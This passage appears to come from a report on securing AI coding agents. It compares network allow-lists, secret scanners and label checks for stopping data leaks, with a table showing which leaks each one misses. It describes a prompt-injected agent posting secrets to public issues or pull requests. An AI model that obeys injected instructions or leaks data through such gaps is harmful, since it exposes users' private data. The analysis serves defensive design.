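Products more commonly limit where an agent can connect, or scan what it sends. In September 2026, GitHub (2026) released a preview that lets companies control which files and network addresses Copilot can use in JetBrains programming tools. GitHub's Agentic Workflows run the agent in a container behind a firewall. But GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warns that an injected agent could put secrets in a public issue, pull request or comment. A firewall that lets the agent use GitHub can't prevent this, because private and public repositories are on the same service.

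A content filter checks the data instead of the destination. Since August 2025, GitHub's hosted MCP server has scanned tool calls to public repositories for exposed secrets such as access keys. GitHub (2025) says it blocks calls containing secrets by default, though users can usually override the block. The scanner can catch a key even if nobody labeled its source, but it would miss other sensitive data, such as a salary. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, also describes a gateway that scans tool responses, so a product called a "gateway" doesn't necessarily track labels.

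The three methods stop different transfers:

| Attempted transfer | Network allow-list that permits GitHub | Secret scanner | Label check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A salary labeled private, to a public pull request | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| An access key wrongly labeled public, to a public pull request | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
| Public text, to an unapproved website | Refuse | Allow | Allow |

Unlike a label check in the client, an allow-list can stop a malicious tool from contacting its developer's server if the tool runs inside the restricted network.
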